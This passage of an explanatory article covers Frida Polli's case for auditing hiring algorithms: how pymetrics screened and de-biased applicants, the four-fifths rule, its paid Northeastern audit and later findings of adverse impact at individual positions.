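# Frida Polli's advocacy for auditing hiring algorithms and New York City's Local Law 144

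## Frida Polli, pymetrics and how its games screen job applicants

Frida Polli is a neuroscientist and entrepreneur who co-founded pymetrics, a company that uses online games and machine-learning models to screen job applicants for large employers. She argues that such software can treat applicants more fairly than human recruiters do, as long as its makers test it for bias and let outsiders check the tests. In 2020 her company opened its code to auditors from Northeastern University. She also supported New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools. Her critics doubt that an audit arranged with a vendor can show that a tool is fair, or that the law has achieved much. Much of the dispute depends on how the pymetrics software screened applicants and what the company meant by bias.

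### Polli's career

Polli spent about a decade in academic neuroscience, where her research used brain imaging, before she went into business. BCG's *Frida Polli*, a profile from her years as chief executive of pymetrics, lists predoctoral work at Harvard Medical School, a doctorate from Suffolk University, a postdoctoral fellowship at MIT and an MBA from Harvard Business School. She launched pymetrics with a former MIT colleague in 2013, a year after finishing the MBA. According to the biography she supplied for the Milken Institute's *Frida Polli*, the company raised about $90 million and worked for multinationals such as Unilever and JP Morgan Chase.

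Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in August 2022. Polli stayed on as Harver's chief data science officer, according to *Dr. Frida Polli*, a page published by Trilantic North America, an investment firm she advises. In 2023 she founded Alethia, which promotes the ethical use of AI, and she has also set up Rosalind Ventures to invest in women who start science companies. Since late 2024 she has been a Visiting Innovation Scholar at MIT's Schwarzman College of Computing, where she leads PRISM, a programme that uses generative AI to model sex differences in health. Hiring is no longer her main work, but she was running pymetrics, which sold hiring software, when she opened its code and lobbied for the New York law.

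### From games to a recommendation

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, the 2021 paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues on the Northeastern audit, describes the screening process as it stood in 2020, based partly on the company's internal documents. A pymetrics job analyst first asked the employer what the job involved and how the employer measured success in it. Current employees in that job then played the games, and the employer gave pymetrics their performance records. The high performers among them, typically 50 to 100 people, formed what pymetrics called the in group.

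Pymetrics derived its twelve games from published psychological studies. Players could not win or lose; the software recorded how they played. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the traits of interest included willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. Each game yielded several numbers, or features, and the code the Northeastern team examined used 64 in all.

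To identify what was distinctive about the in group, pymetrics compared it with an out group, a sample drawn from its database of more than two million past players and chosen to resemble the likely applicants. The model therefore learned to distinguish the client's good employees from a broad pool of other players, not from the client's weaker employees. A high score meant that an applicant played like the good employees.

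Before training, a data scientist cleaned the records, removing players who had missed more than two games. The software filled other gaps with the feature's median, pulled extreme values back to a set limit, corrected for differences between phone and browser play, and put all features on a common scale.

The model was a support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. It represents each player as a point in a space with one dimension for every feature and finds the boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. A new player's score depends on which side of the boundary their point is on and how far it is from the boundary. Wilson and colleagues thought this was a reasonable choice for a problem with few features and few labelled examples. For a typical job, pymetrics had at most a hundred or so positive examples.

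Applicants then played the same games, and the model sorted them by score. The cut-offs were usually the 50th and 70th percentiles. Applicants at or above the 70th were "Highly Recommended", those between the two were "Recommended", and the rest were "Not Recommended". The client received information about the high scorers and could then read résumés and hold interviews.

Parts of the screening varied by client and over time. Bommasani and colleagues, who studied four million applications from December 2018 to December 2022, report that applicants played either 12 or 16 games. In their account, the model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those above 0.5, though some clients preferred three or five tiers. Pymetrics also kept an applicant's results and reused them for any other job it screened within 330 days, so one session could count with several employers. A position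 drew 2,404 applications on average. With that many applicants, a recruiter is unlikely to look at anyone the model has not recommended, and Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection.

### Disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

Pymetrics considered a model fair if it avoided both kinds of employment discrimination recognised under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, as when a recruiter throws away a résumé because the name on it sounds Black. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral procedure excludes one group much more than another, regardless of intent.

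Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook, two pymetrics executives and the co-founder of another hiring-technology firm, adopt this legal definition of fairness in a chapter on recruitment. They illustrate disparate impact with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma and minimum scores on two written tests for jobs in every department except the lowest-paid one. The requirements did not mention race, but 58% of white people passed the tests, compared with 6% of Black people.

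A gap of this kind, which the law calls adverse impact, obliges the employer to justify the procedure by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity, as Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. That usually means evidence of validity, the degree to which an assessment predicts job performance. Even an employer who succeeds can lose if the plaintiff points to a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the business as well.

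The four-fifths rule is a way of deciding when a gap is large enough to deserve this scrutiny. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued in 1978. The calculation starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the procedure passes. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio:

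$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the procedure passes 60 from A and 45 from B. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the impact ratio for B is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. This is below 0.8, so the procedure fails. If it had passed three more people from B, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, just enough for the procedure to pass. By the same calculation, the tests at Duke Power had a ratio of about 0.10.

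The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. With 20 applicants in each group, 12 passes against 9 also gives 0.75, but a gap of three people could easily be luck. Investigators therefore add a test of statistical significance. The one that Bommasani and colleagues use divides the gap between the two selection rates by the variation that chance alone would produce:

$$z = \frac{s_A - s_B}{\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

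Here $s$ is a group's selection rate, $n$ its number of applicants and $\hat{p}$ the selection rate for both groups together. A $z$ of 1.96 or more counts as significant. The gap is therefore significant for the groups of 100, where $z$ is about 2.12, but not for the groups of 20, where it is about 0.95. The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. If 600 of 1,000 pass in one group and 500 of 1,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.83, which passes the four-fifths test, but $z$ is about 4.5, and chance alone would very rarely produce so large a gap.

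For these reasons, the courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as the legal test of discrimination. Raghavan and Kim cite judgments in which a ratio below 0.8 was not enough to make a case, usually because the sample was small, and others in which a ratio above 0.8 did not protect the employer. The 1978 guidelines also allowed exceptions in both directions.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, announced in mid-2026 that it planned to rescind the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the projected date of the final rule and January 2027 as the date it would take effect. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the rescission had reached the White House for review by October. Applicants and state agencies could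 still bring disparate-impact cases after a rescission, because Congress wrote that liability into Title VII itself.

### How pymetrics de-biased a model

A model built to find applicants who resemble a firm's successful employees will pick up whatever those employees have in common, including ways of playing the games that correlate with sex or race but have nothing to do with the work. Trindel, Polli and Glazebrook concede that where the successful staff are mostly white and male, a tool modelled on them is likely to disadvantage everyone else unless somebody inspects and corrects it. Their company corrected its models after training them and before using them on applicants, a step it called de-biasing.

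It relied on a third set of players, the bias group. After the games, pymetrics invited players to fill in an optional survey on gender and race, and it told the auditors that more than 75% did. From these volunteers it assembled a group of typically over 10,000, with the protected groups in equal proportions. A data scientist ran the newly trained model on the bias group and compared pass rates between men and women, and among Asian, Black, Hispanic, white and multiracial players. Under the company's rules, a model could go to a client only if the lowest ratio of pass rates was at least 0.8 at both the 50th and the 70th percentile. Testing at two cut-offs matters because a small difference in average scores usually produces a larger relative gap in pass rates as the cut-off rises.

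Suppose a bank's best traders take more risks in the games than the out group does, and men in the bias group take more risks than women. A model that relies heavily on risk-taking might pass 60% of the men and 45% of the women, a ratio of 0.75, and fail the fairness test. The data scientist could trace the gap to the risk features, give them less weight or drop them, and test again. The next version might pass 56% of men and 50% of women, a ratio of 0.89, but be somewhat worse at picking out people who play like the traders. Pymetrics repeated this process until a model met its standards for both prediction and fairness. If none did, the job analyst could go back to the client and reconsider which employees belonged in the in group. If that didn't work either, pymetrics deployed nothing.

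Descriptions of this search differ in an important way. Trindel and colleagues write that pymetrics chose the version that best identified successful employees while being least likely to cause disparate impact, and they compare the process to the legal search for a less discriminatory alternative. Wilson and colleagues write in their step-by-step account that the company deployed the best-performing model that met the fairness criteria. On that reading, 0.8 is a minimum, and a model with a ratio of 0.81 that predicted slightly better would be chosen over one with a ratio of 0.95.

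Pymetrics used race and gender data to test its models but not to train them, mainly for legal reasons. A model that took an applicant's race as an input would score two people differently for playing identically, which invites a charge of disparate treatment. Employers are also often unwilling to disclose the race and gender of their staff to a vendor. The Northeastern auditors checked the code and confirmed that the training data contained neither demographic information nor obvious proxies for it, such as postcodes. Testing still required demographic data because impact ratios cannot be computed without it. The models did not use an applicant's race or gender to calculate a score, but both influenced the models' design, because the results for the bias group determined which features were kept.

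The test was also limited because it measured pass rates in a balanced sample of past players that pymetrics had assembled, and the people who apply for a particular job may play differently. According to Trindel and colleagues, pymetrics tested its models again on real applicants and rebuilt them annually where the results could be improved.

### What audit-AI made public

In May 2018 pymetrics put its testing code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, under a licence that lets anyone use and alter it. The package, *audit-AI* (2018), is a library for the Python programming language, and its code last changed in July 2020. Priyanka Jain, a product lead at pymetrics, told InfoQ (2018) that people who build AI have a responsibility to share whatever helps others build it well.

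The code takes a model's outputs and each person's demographic group and returns the "bias ratio", the documentation's term for the lowest group's pass rate divided by the highest group's. In the documentation's example, each of four groups has 1,000 people, and 250 Asian, 270 Black, 240 Hispanic and 260 white people pass. The model passes with a ratio of 24/27, or 0.89. It also passes the chi-squared test, a common check on whether differences among several groups exceed what chance would produce.

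The library also offers Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, a z-test, and a Bayes factor, which compares the evidence for a difference with the evidence for none. For models that give a score instead of a yes or no, it can compare average scores using analysis of variance and plot how the results change as the cut-off moves. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test checks for differences over time or between regions. None of this depends on how the model works inside. In VentureBeat's *Pymetrics open sources Audit AI, an algorithm bias detection tool*, Lewis Baker, the company's lead data scientist, said the code could take the output of "virtually any machine learning technique". The documentation mentions credit scores and predictions of reoffending as possible uses.

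The documentation is less accurate about the law than about the statistics. It describes the four-fifths threshold as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", the misreading that Raghavan and Kim set out to correct. It also presents the library as a way to "measure and mitigate" discrimination, but the techniques it lists only measure it. The model-building code, which stayed private, did the mitigation by searching for features to drop or down-weight. The example data in the repository concern German borrowers and students' grades, not job applicants.

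Publication therefore let outsiders check the company's calculations and use them on their own models. To test a pymetrics model, they also needed applicants' scores matched to their race and gender, which were not published. Seeing how the company built its models required its permission, and the Northeastern team obtained that permission by contract in March 2020.

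## Polli's case that tested software can be fairer than human hiring, and the case against it

Polli called hiring software "incredibly positive" in an interview with Fortune (2021), but warned that it could do a lot of harm without more transparency. Employers with thousands of applicants have to filter them somehow, and she thinks a model that has been tested and corrected does this more fairly than recruiters and older tests. *Cognitive Science as a New People Science for the Future of Work* (Polli, Kassir and colleagues, 2021) makes the argument most fully. It is a research brief written for an MIT task force by four people from pymetrics and the MIT neuroscientist John Gabrieli.

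### Recruiters and traditional tests

Her evidence about recruiters is strong, and none of it comes from pymetrics. For decades, researchers have sent employers matched résumés that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex. Lincoln Quillian and colleagues pooled such experiments in 2017. Their main result, which Polli and colleagues cite, was that white applicants received 36% more invitations to interview than Black applicants and 24% more than Hispanic applicants. Trindel and colleagues add that discrimination against Black applicants had not declined since the late 1980s. Polli doubts that employers can eliminate this discrimination through training. In an interview for the CFA Institute, *How AI and Neuroscience Can Reduce Bias in Hiring* (2020), she argued that unconscious-bias training creates false confidence.

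Many large employers also use standardised tests, including tests of general mental ability, which resemble IQ tests. According to an estimate in the MIT brief, a test that passes 50% of white applicants will pass only 16% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.32. The ratio depends on the gap between the groups' average scores and on the pass mark. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, then

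$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{1-\Phi(c+d)}{1-\Phi(c)}$$

Here $c$ is the pass mark, in standard deviations above the white average, $d$ is the gap between the two averages in the same units, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the curve below $x$. On these tests, $d$ is typically about 1. With that gap and the pass mark at the white average, the formula gives 0.16 / 0.50, or 0.32. An employer who passed 90% of white applicants would get a ratio of 0.68, and one who passed only 20% would get 0.16. Such a test fails the four-fifths rule at almost any pass mark that would usefully shorten the list.

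Employers may still use the test if they can show it is valid, which Polli considers a loophole. Much of the case for validity dates from the 1980s, when the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt combined many earlier studies, corrected the results for statistical noise, and concluded that general mental ability predicts performance in every kind of job. Polli and colleagues object that the corrections estimate what the correlation would be under perfect conditions, not what an employer would see, and that job performance is treated as one quantity, often a supervisor's rating. Paul Sackett and colleagues reworked the corrections in 2021 and found that the standard estimate, a correlation of 0.51, was much too high.

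The tests that seem to predict job performance best also exclude the most minority applicants, a conflict psychologists call the diversity–validity dilemma. Polli and her co-workers think it arises largely from how psychologists built tests. Psychologists aimed for the best prediction and looked at group differences afterwards, whereas a computer can produce many versions of a model and search for one that predicts well with small differences between groups.

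Defenders of ability tests define bias differently, as over- or underestimating how well a group will perform. *Fact and Fiction in Cognitive Ability Testing for Admissions and Hiring Decisions* lists the claim that the tests are biased in this way among persistent but mistaken beliefs about them. In a thesis on commercial hiring tools, Hilliard (2025) explains that psychologists treat bias and fairness as separate concepts, while machine-learning researchers tend to merge them. A test can therefore have a ratio of 0.32 and still be unbiased in the psychologist's sense. The pymetrics side replies that if supervisors underrate Black employees, a test whose results match their ratings will look unbiased when it isn't.

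### Why Polli thinks software is easier to correct

Polli then argues that developers can inspect a model, find what causes a gap and change it before anyone applies. Nobody can do this with a recruiter's brain. Polli and colleagues write that "it is inevitably easier to fix the algorithms than the people". They add that pymetrics starts from better data. Polli told HCM Technology Report that watching people's behaviour gives more objective information about their soft skills than asking them questions. Applicants who fill in a questionnaire want to look good, and two people who call themselves hard-working may have different standards.

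Software can also assess every applicant. In its 2023 white paper *Removing Bias from Talent Decisions with Artificial Intelligence*, pymetrics said that a job attracts 250 applications on average. It argued that recruiters who lack time to read them all concentrate on candidates from elite universities and employee referrals, two groups that are less diverse than the full pool. Assessing everyone is an advantage, although the usual pymetrics cut-off still ruled out about half of the people it assessed.

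The company's comparison of selection methods is weaker. According to the white paper, cognitive tests select 32 applicants of colour for every 100 white applicants and résumé review selects 74, so neither meets the four-fifths rule. The résumé figure matches Quillian's result for Black applicants (100/136, or 0.74), but his result for Hispanic applicants gives 100/124, or 0.81, which passes. The experiments also compared people with equivalent résumés, whereas an impact ratio compares everyone who applied, so the experiments show that employers discriminate but not what impact ratio résumé review produces in practice.

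The evidence on pymetrics' own models came from the company itself. The MIT brief reports on five models, for data science, systems engineering, front-end engineering, digital marketing and software development. All five passed the four-fifths test before deployment. Their average ratio was 0.84, far better than 0.32 but close to the company's required minimum of 0.8. The company later reported higher figures from real applicants.

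Cowgill (2018), *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, offers some independent support for a modest version of the claim. It models an algorithm that learns from biased human decisions. If those decisions are also erratic, recruiters let through some people they would normally reject, and the algorithm can learn from those people's later success that the recruiters were wrong. Cowgill concludes that algorithms would remove bias completely only under extreme conditions and will more plausibly reduce it. pymetrics went further in its marketing and described its behavioural data as "free of bias", but it also de-biased its models, which would have been unnecessary if that description were literally true.

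### How pymetrics compared with 17 other vendors

Miranda Bogen of Upturn, a civil-rights group that studies technology, reached the opposite conclusion from Polli. In *All the Ways Hiring Algorithms Can Introduce Bias*, she argues that predictive hiring tools are far more likely to erode equity than to promote it. For *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019) started with a list of 322 recruitment firms and identified 18 that sold algorithmic assessments for screening applicants. In April 2019 they reviewed what those firms disclosed in every page, white paper and webinar on their websites, but they had no access to models or data. They thank Polli and two of her colleagues, among many others, for comments.

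Fifteen of the 18 vendors at least mentioned bias, but only seven discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products. Three (pymetrics, HireVue and PredictiveHire) named the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and colleagues credit pymetrics and HireVue with describing in detail how they de-biased models, and note that pymetrics had published its testing code. Harver, which later bought pymetrics, offered no information about bias or validation.

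Pymetrics disclosed less about validation. Raghavan and colleagues found only a small case study. Another vendor, Good&Co, had published fairly rigorous studies of its personality questionnaire, though not of the algorithm that used the answers. By the industry's standards in 2019, pymetrics was unusually open about whether its models passed similar shares of each group, but not about whether they picked good employees.

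Raghavan and colleagues also agree with Polli that traditional tests often disadvantage minority applicants who perform about as well at work as white colleagues, and that subjective evaluations and unrepresentative samples affect human hiring at least as much as hiring software. But they question what the vendors' methods can establish.

### Copying the present workforce

Quartz reported that tools trained on the résumés of top performers tend to find candidates who look just like the existing workforce. Games remove some of the problem because they don't record which university somebody attended. But even with games, an employer has no data on how the people it rejected would have performed, a problem that Raghavan and colleagues identify. If a bank has always hired one kind of trader, its records can't show whether another kind would have done better.

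Polli and colleagues concede that nobody knows for certain who the best employees would have been under fair hiring. To address this, they recommend that employers identify high performers by objective measures such as sales revenue, because managers' ratings reflect managers' prejudices. They also argue that many cognitive traits do not differ by sex or race, so a model based on even a homogeneous set of employees can find good matches in every group.

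The first remedy helps only in jobs with such measures, and a salesperson's revenue may depend partly on which clients the manager assigned. The second is hard to reconcile with the de-biasing process, in which pymetrics dropped or down-weighted features because they differed between groups. De-biasing answers the worry that a model will favour white men because the current staff are white men, but the model can still favour one temperament. Polli and colleagues see this as matching people to jobs. They say a short attention span might hurt an accountant and help a salesperson, though whether it does help is a question about validity.

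### Whether the games predict performance

For the five models in the MIT brief, Polli and colleagues report an average recall of 81.4% and an average accuracy of 70.4%. Recall is the share of high performers that a model identified, and accuracy is the share of all players that it classified correctly. To get these figures, pymetrics trained each model on 80% of the players and tested it on the other 20%, rotating the groups until every player had been in the test group once. Choosing half the players at random would find only about half of the high performers, so the models did better than chance.

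Data scientists may play the games differently from the general pool because of their age, their education or what they do all day. A model could pick up any of these differences without identifying what makes a data scientist good at the job. The five models also drew on employees from several employers, unlike the models that pymetrics built for a single client.

A direct test would score applicants, hire some of them regardless of score, and check a year or two later whether the high scorers did better. Psychologists call the result predictive validity. pymetrics says on its website that it does both predictive validation and the easier kind, which uses current employees. Trindel and colleagues write that the company checked its models against later performance. Neither source gives results. The company's researchers have since named predictive validity in real hiring as a subject for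 future research, so the claim still lacks published support.

Polli's other defence is that the games come from established science. In one, the flanker task, players see a row of arrows and respond to the middle arrow or the outer ones, depending on their colour. It measures how well people shift attention. Polli and colleagues cite research in which it predicted supervisors' ratings better than tests of general mental ability, although elsewhere in the brief they call such ratings very poor measures of real success. Another, the Dictator Game, measures altruism by how much money a player gives to an anonymous partner. Evidence that a game measures a trait leaves open whether a particular employer's model gives that trait the right weight.

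*Predictive Validity of Soft Skills Measures*, the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action's review of 50 studies from 40 years, found no way of measuring soft skills that reliably predicted employment outcomes across settings. This is some reason for caution, though the review was not about pymetrics, and success in the labour market is not the same as performance in one job. Hilliard's tests of two commercial tools are more encouraging, and suggest that machine-learning scoring can make an assessment more valid.

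In SHRM's *AI Says I Have a 12% Chance of Succeeding at My Job*, a writer with 25 years' experience describes being given a 12% chance of lasting one year as a writer. One case cannot refute a probability forecast, but this one does show what pymetrics gave up by ignoring work experience. Polli and colleagues respond to such concerns by saying that a low score does not mean a person would fail in the job, only that other candidates rank higher. That distinction makes little difference to an applicant competing with thousands of others.

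### What equal pass rates leave out

A coin toss would select about the same share of every group, so its impact ratio would be about 1. It would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though it doesn't predict job performance. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a vendor's clients have no legal duty to validate a tool that passes this rule. Polli complains that employers can keep a test with a large adverse impact if it is valid, but the same rules also let them keep a test with no proven validity if its adverse impact is small.

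Raghavan and colleagues are particularly concerned about differential validity, where a test ranks the members of one group more accurately than those of another. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, half of each group would do the job well, and a model passes 50 men and 50 women. The impact ratio is 1, so a developer who checks only pass rates will see nothing wrong. But if 40 of the men who pass are capable and only 25 of the women are, the model is sorting men fairly well and women at random. It has rejected a fifth of the capable men and half of the capable women.

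Polli and colleagues come closest to a reply when they write that a model 20% less accurate for women than for men may seem unfair, but that human evaluators may be far worse. That could be true, but they give no figures for it. They report the five models' pass rates by sex and ethnicity, but they report accuracy only for everyone combined.

The legal standing of de-biasing was also unsettled when Raghavan and colleagues wrote. In theory, the best way to equalise pass rates is to rank applicants within their own group and take the same share from each, because this selects the most promising people in every group. The US Employment Service did something similar with its General Aptitude Test Battery, reporting scores as percentiles among Black, Hispanic or other applicants. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment, and Congress banned it in 1991. Vendors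 such as pymetrics avoided it by scoring everyone with the same formula, but a feature dropped in de-biasing may have carried useful information about applicants in every group.

Raghavan and colleagues knew of no court that had ruled on this approach, and they asked the EEOC to clarify its position. They also saw an argument for the approach. If a vendor can easily reduce a model's adverse impact without making it much less accurate, an employer who declines the change may be liable for ignoring a less discriminatory alternative.

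### Disabled applicants

Polli presents the games as good for people whose minds work unusually. She and her co-authors criticise personality tests for marking down people with high neuroticism scores, who include many women and people with mood disorders. They argue that no result in a pymetrics game is good or bad for every job.

Disability advocates object that the games themselves can put disabled applicants at a disadvantage. One pymetrics exercise asks players to judge emotions from photographs of faces. Just Security, citing a paper by the Center for Democracy and Technology, reported that autistic people tend to score lower on such tasks, which matters if the job does not require the skill. In a later study from the same centre, *The Impact of Digitized Hiring Assessments on Disabled Workers*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) found more generally that digital assessments disadvantaged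 disabled workers and tired them cognitively and emotionally.

pymetrics offered adapted versions of its games for colour blindness, dyslexia and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and its researchers found that applicants who chose them passed at about the same rate as others. The company chose these three conditions because research on adapting tests for them already existed. It offered no equivalent for autism, and an applicant who needed something else had to rely on the employer's legal duty to provide another form of assessment.

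The comparison also misses anyone who keeps a disability private. NBC New York cites a survey by Inclusively, a company that sells workplace accommodations, in which 56% of disabled workers did not disclose needing one. In the pymetrics figures, an applicant with dyslexia who took the standard games and failed would count as someone without an accommodation. Testing on the bias group could not reveal the problem before deployment either, because the group's survey covered only gender and race.

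## Whether audits arranged with pymetrics showed that its tool was fair

In the summer of 2020 four computer scientists at Northeastern University, led by Christo Wilson, tested whether pymetrics' software did what the company said it did. They were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", and they published two accounts of it. Wilson, Mislove and the other two auditors wrote the report they delivered to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without co-authors from pymetrics. The four auditors wrote the conference paper that followed in 2021 with Polli and three other pymetrics employees.

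### What the auditors tested

Pymetrics claimed that every model it deployed met the four-fifths rule when tested on the bias group, a set of past players whose race and gender were known. Wilson and colleagues asked five questions about this claim. Did the code calculate impact ratios correctly? Did the models use race or gender as an input? Could bad training data get a biased model past the checks? Could a careless or dishonest employee do the same? Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the results?

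Pymetrics gave the auditors eight notebooks, the files in which its data scientists built models step by step. One was a blank template. Six came from recent client projects whose models had gone live. Pymetrics had picked five of these at random, and the sixth involved a client that wanted extensive changes to the bias tests. The eighth notebook came with the data behind its model, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. They also watched a pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model, to confirm that the notebooks matched what the company did.

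The code calculated the ratios correctly, and the models did not use demographic data as an input. To answer the third question, the auditors acted as a dishonest client. A client supplies the game records of its best employees, so it could send only white men's records, or have one employee play 50 times and pass the results off as those of 50 people. The auditors made up training data of this kind, including groups with too many white men. In some trials the software found a model that met the four-fifths rule, in others it found none and the process stopped, and no biased model got through unflagged.

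However, a data scientist could have built a model, skipped the bias test and uploaded the result. Nothing in the code prevented this, and the live system did not repeat the test. The only safeguard was a manual review, in which the data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, copying in the pass rates by hand, and a second data scientist reviewed it. Wilson and colleagues thought this gave reasonable protection, because two people would have to collude to release a biased model deliberately. They did not report checking how carefully reviewers had followed the procedure.

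The auditors' fifth question led them to examine missing data. About a quarter of the players in the bias group they received lacked at least one score, and Black players tended to lack more scores than others. Pymetrics filled each gap with the median for all players, although men and women, and different racial groups, often played differently. This could make Black players look more typical than they were and hide a difference in pass rates. The auditors took the 8,120 players with complete records, deleted between 10% and 50% of the values, and compared seven ways of filling them in again, of which the median did worst. But when they filled the gaps in the bias group with the better methods and retested the model pymetrics had chosen, it still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

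They also trained new models on data completed by the other methods. In the auditors' own report, one of these models was fairer than the original at the 80th percentile but identified only 68% of high performers, compared with the original's 75%. Another was about as fair as the original and identified 77%. These differences are small and come from one client's data, so they hardly affect the verdict, but the joint paper omits them and says that no alternative outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance".

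### Payment, secrecy and shared authorship

Pymetrics paid for the audit under a contract it signed with Northeastern University in March 2020, which set the price at $104,465 in three instalments. The auditors knew that taking the money would raise doubts about their objectivity. They took it because a norm of unpaid audits would exclude people who could not afford to do them, and because graduate students were doing some of the work. The university received the money as a grant, all of it before the team delivered its findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment over a bad result. Wilson also agreed not to work for the company's competitors. He published this agreement, the contract and the budget on *Algorithm Audits*, a page on his website.

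Under the contract, pymetrics had 30 days to review anything the auditors planned to publish. It could have trade secrets removed, but could not edit or block the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems during those 30 days and have the fixes described in the publication. The company asked the auditors to remove the report's section on model training, and the joint paper includes a less detailed version of that section.

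These terms protect well against pressure over a single result, but they do less about auditors' incentives in general. The company still chose its auditors, and auditors who want more audit work have a reason to avoid a reputation for failing clients. That reason is weaker for university researchers with other work than for a firm that depends on audit fees.

The tests were also less secret than the joint paper suggests. Wilson and colleagues write that they told pymetrics only that they would examine how it built and tested models, and that they might use fake data. But the work plan attached to the contract proposed training groups that were 100% or 90% white men, so the company knew the main way they would test the tool months in advance. This would matter if pymetrics had prepared special code for the auditors. The auditors assumed it had not, and the live demonstration gave some support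 to that assumption.

Pymetrics staff co-wrote the joint paper. According to a footnote, they contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the methods or results of the audit. The separate report is a better answer to doubts about shared authorship, because pymetrics staff wrote none of it and it reaches the same verdict.

### What the audit left out

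Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the company's use of the four-fifths rule as its measure of fairness, its choice of racial and gender categories, or its practice of correcting models after training them. They also agreed not to test combined groups, such as Black women. According to the joint paper, pymetrics was interested in combined groups but worried about the legal risk, because a company that chooses a less accurate model to meet a standard regulators do not require may give someone grounds to sue.

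The auditors did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, which they thought was beyond their expertise as computer scientists, but they encouraged pymetrics to publish the validation studies it had shown them in confidence. They also left out models customised for particular clients and four newer games that tested numerical and logical reasoning.

The most important omission was the company's annual check on models already in use. The work plan had included a walk-through of the review pymetrics did after a model had been live for 12 months, but the final report lists the annual checks among the things the team did not audit. Yet the auditors relied on these checks. They could not establish whether the bias group resembled the applicants for a given job, and they considered retesting on real applicants a reasonable safeguard.

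According to pymetrics, the players in the bias group came from 191 countries, and the company's client projects covered 16 of the 23 major occupational groups in a US government classification. In a company study of about 40,000 applicants to four clients, people's willingness to state their race and gender varied little between groups. This is evidence that the bias group was varied, but it could still differ from the applicants for one bank's trading desk.

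The report also quotes pymetrics's technical documentation on how to choose among models that passed. Data scientists were to prefer the less biased of two equally valid models, so fairness beyond the pass mark served as a tie-breaker.

### What happened to real applicants

Sara Kassir, Polli and two co-authors published results for real applicants in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues report that this study found no group differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US law, but pooled applications across all jobs and employers. They repeated the pooled analysis on 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers and got a similar result. Pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold.

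Then they tested each position separately and found many that failed.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.87%) | 115,317 (14.74%) |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
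| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For job A, the model passes 70 Black applicants and 60 white applicants. For job B, it passes 42 Black applicants and 60 white applicants. Across both jobs, 112 of 200 Black applicants and 120 of 200 white applicants pass, so the aggregate ratio is 0.56 / 0.60, or 0.93. But the ratio for job B is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance ($z$ is about 2.5). The high pass rate for Black applicants to job A offsets this gap in the aggregate ratio, but it doesn't help the Black applicants rejected for job B.

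In *Q&A*, an interview by Smith (2026), the economist Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, describes a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. She says this is roughly what the team found. Large reversals of this kind appear to have been rare, since only 4 of the 877 positions tested in the paper showed adverse impact against white applicants. Pooling jobs can hide a problem even without such reversals, because small gaps in most jobs can dilute large gaps in the rest.

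Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is at best an incomplete reading of the federal guidelines, which are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer and apply job by job. Under pymetrics' own fairness procedure, quoted in the Northeastern report, staff were also supposed to calculate impact ratios separately for every combination of position and location. Polli and her co-authors therefore used a less demanding test for the results they published in 2023 than the company's written procedure called for.

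### How much weight the figures can bear

The 10.62% refers only to the 772 of the 1,746 positions that had at least 30 applicants with known race and enough data on Black applicants. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) applies it to all the jobs in the dataset. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the researchers' own summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but the figure is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to them.

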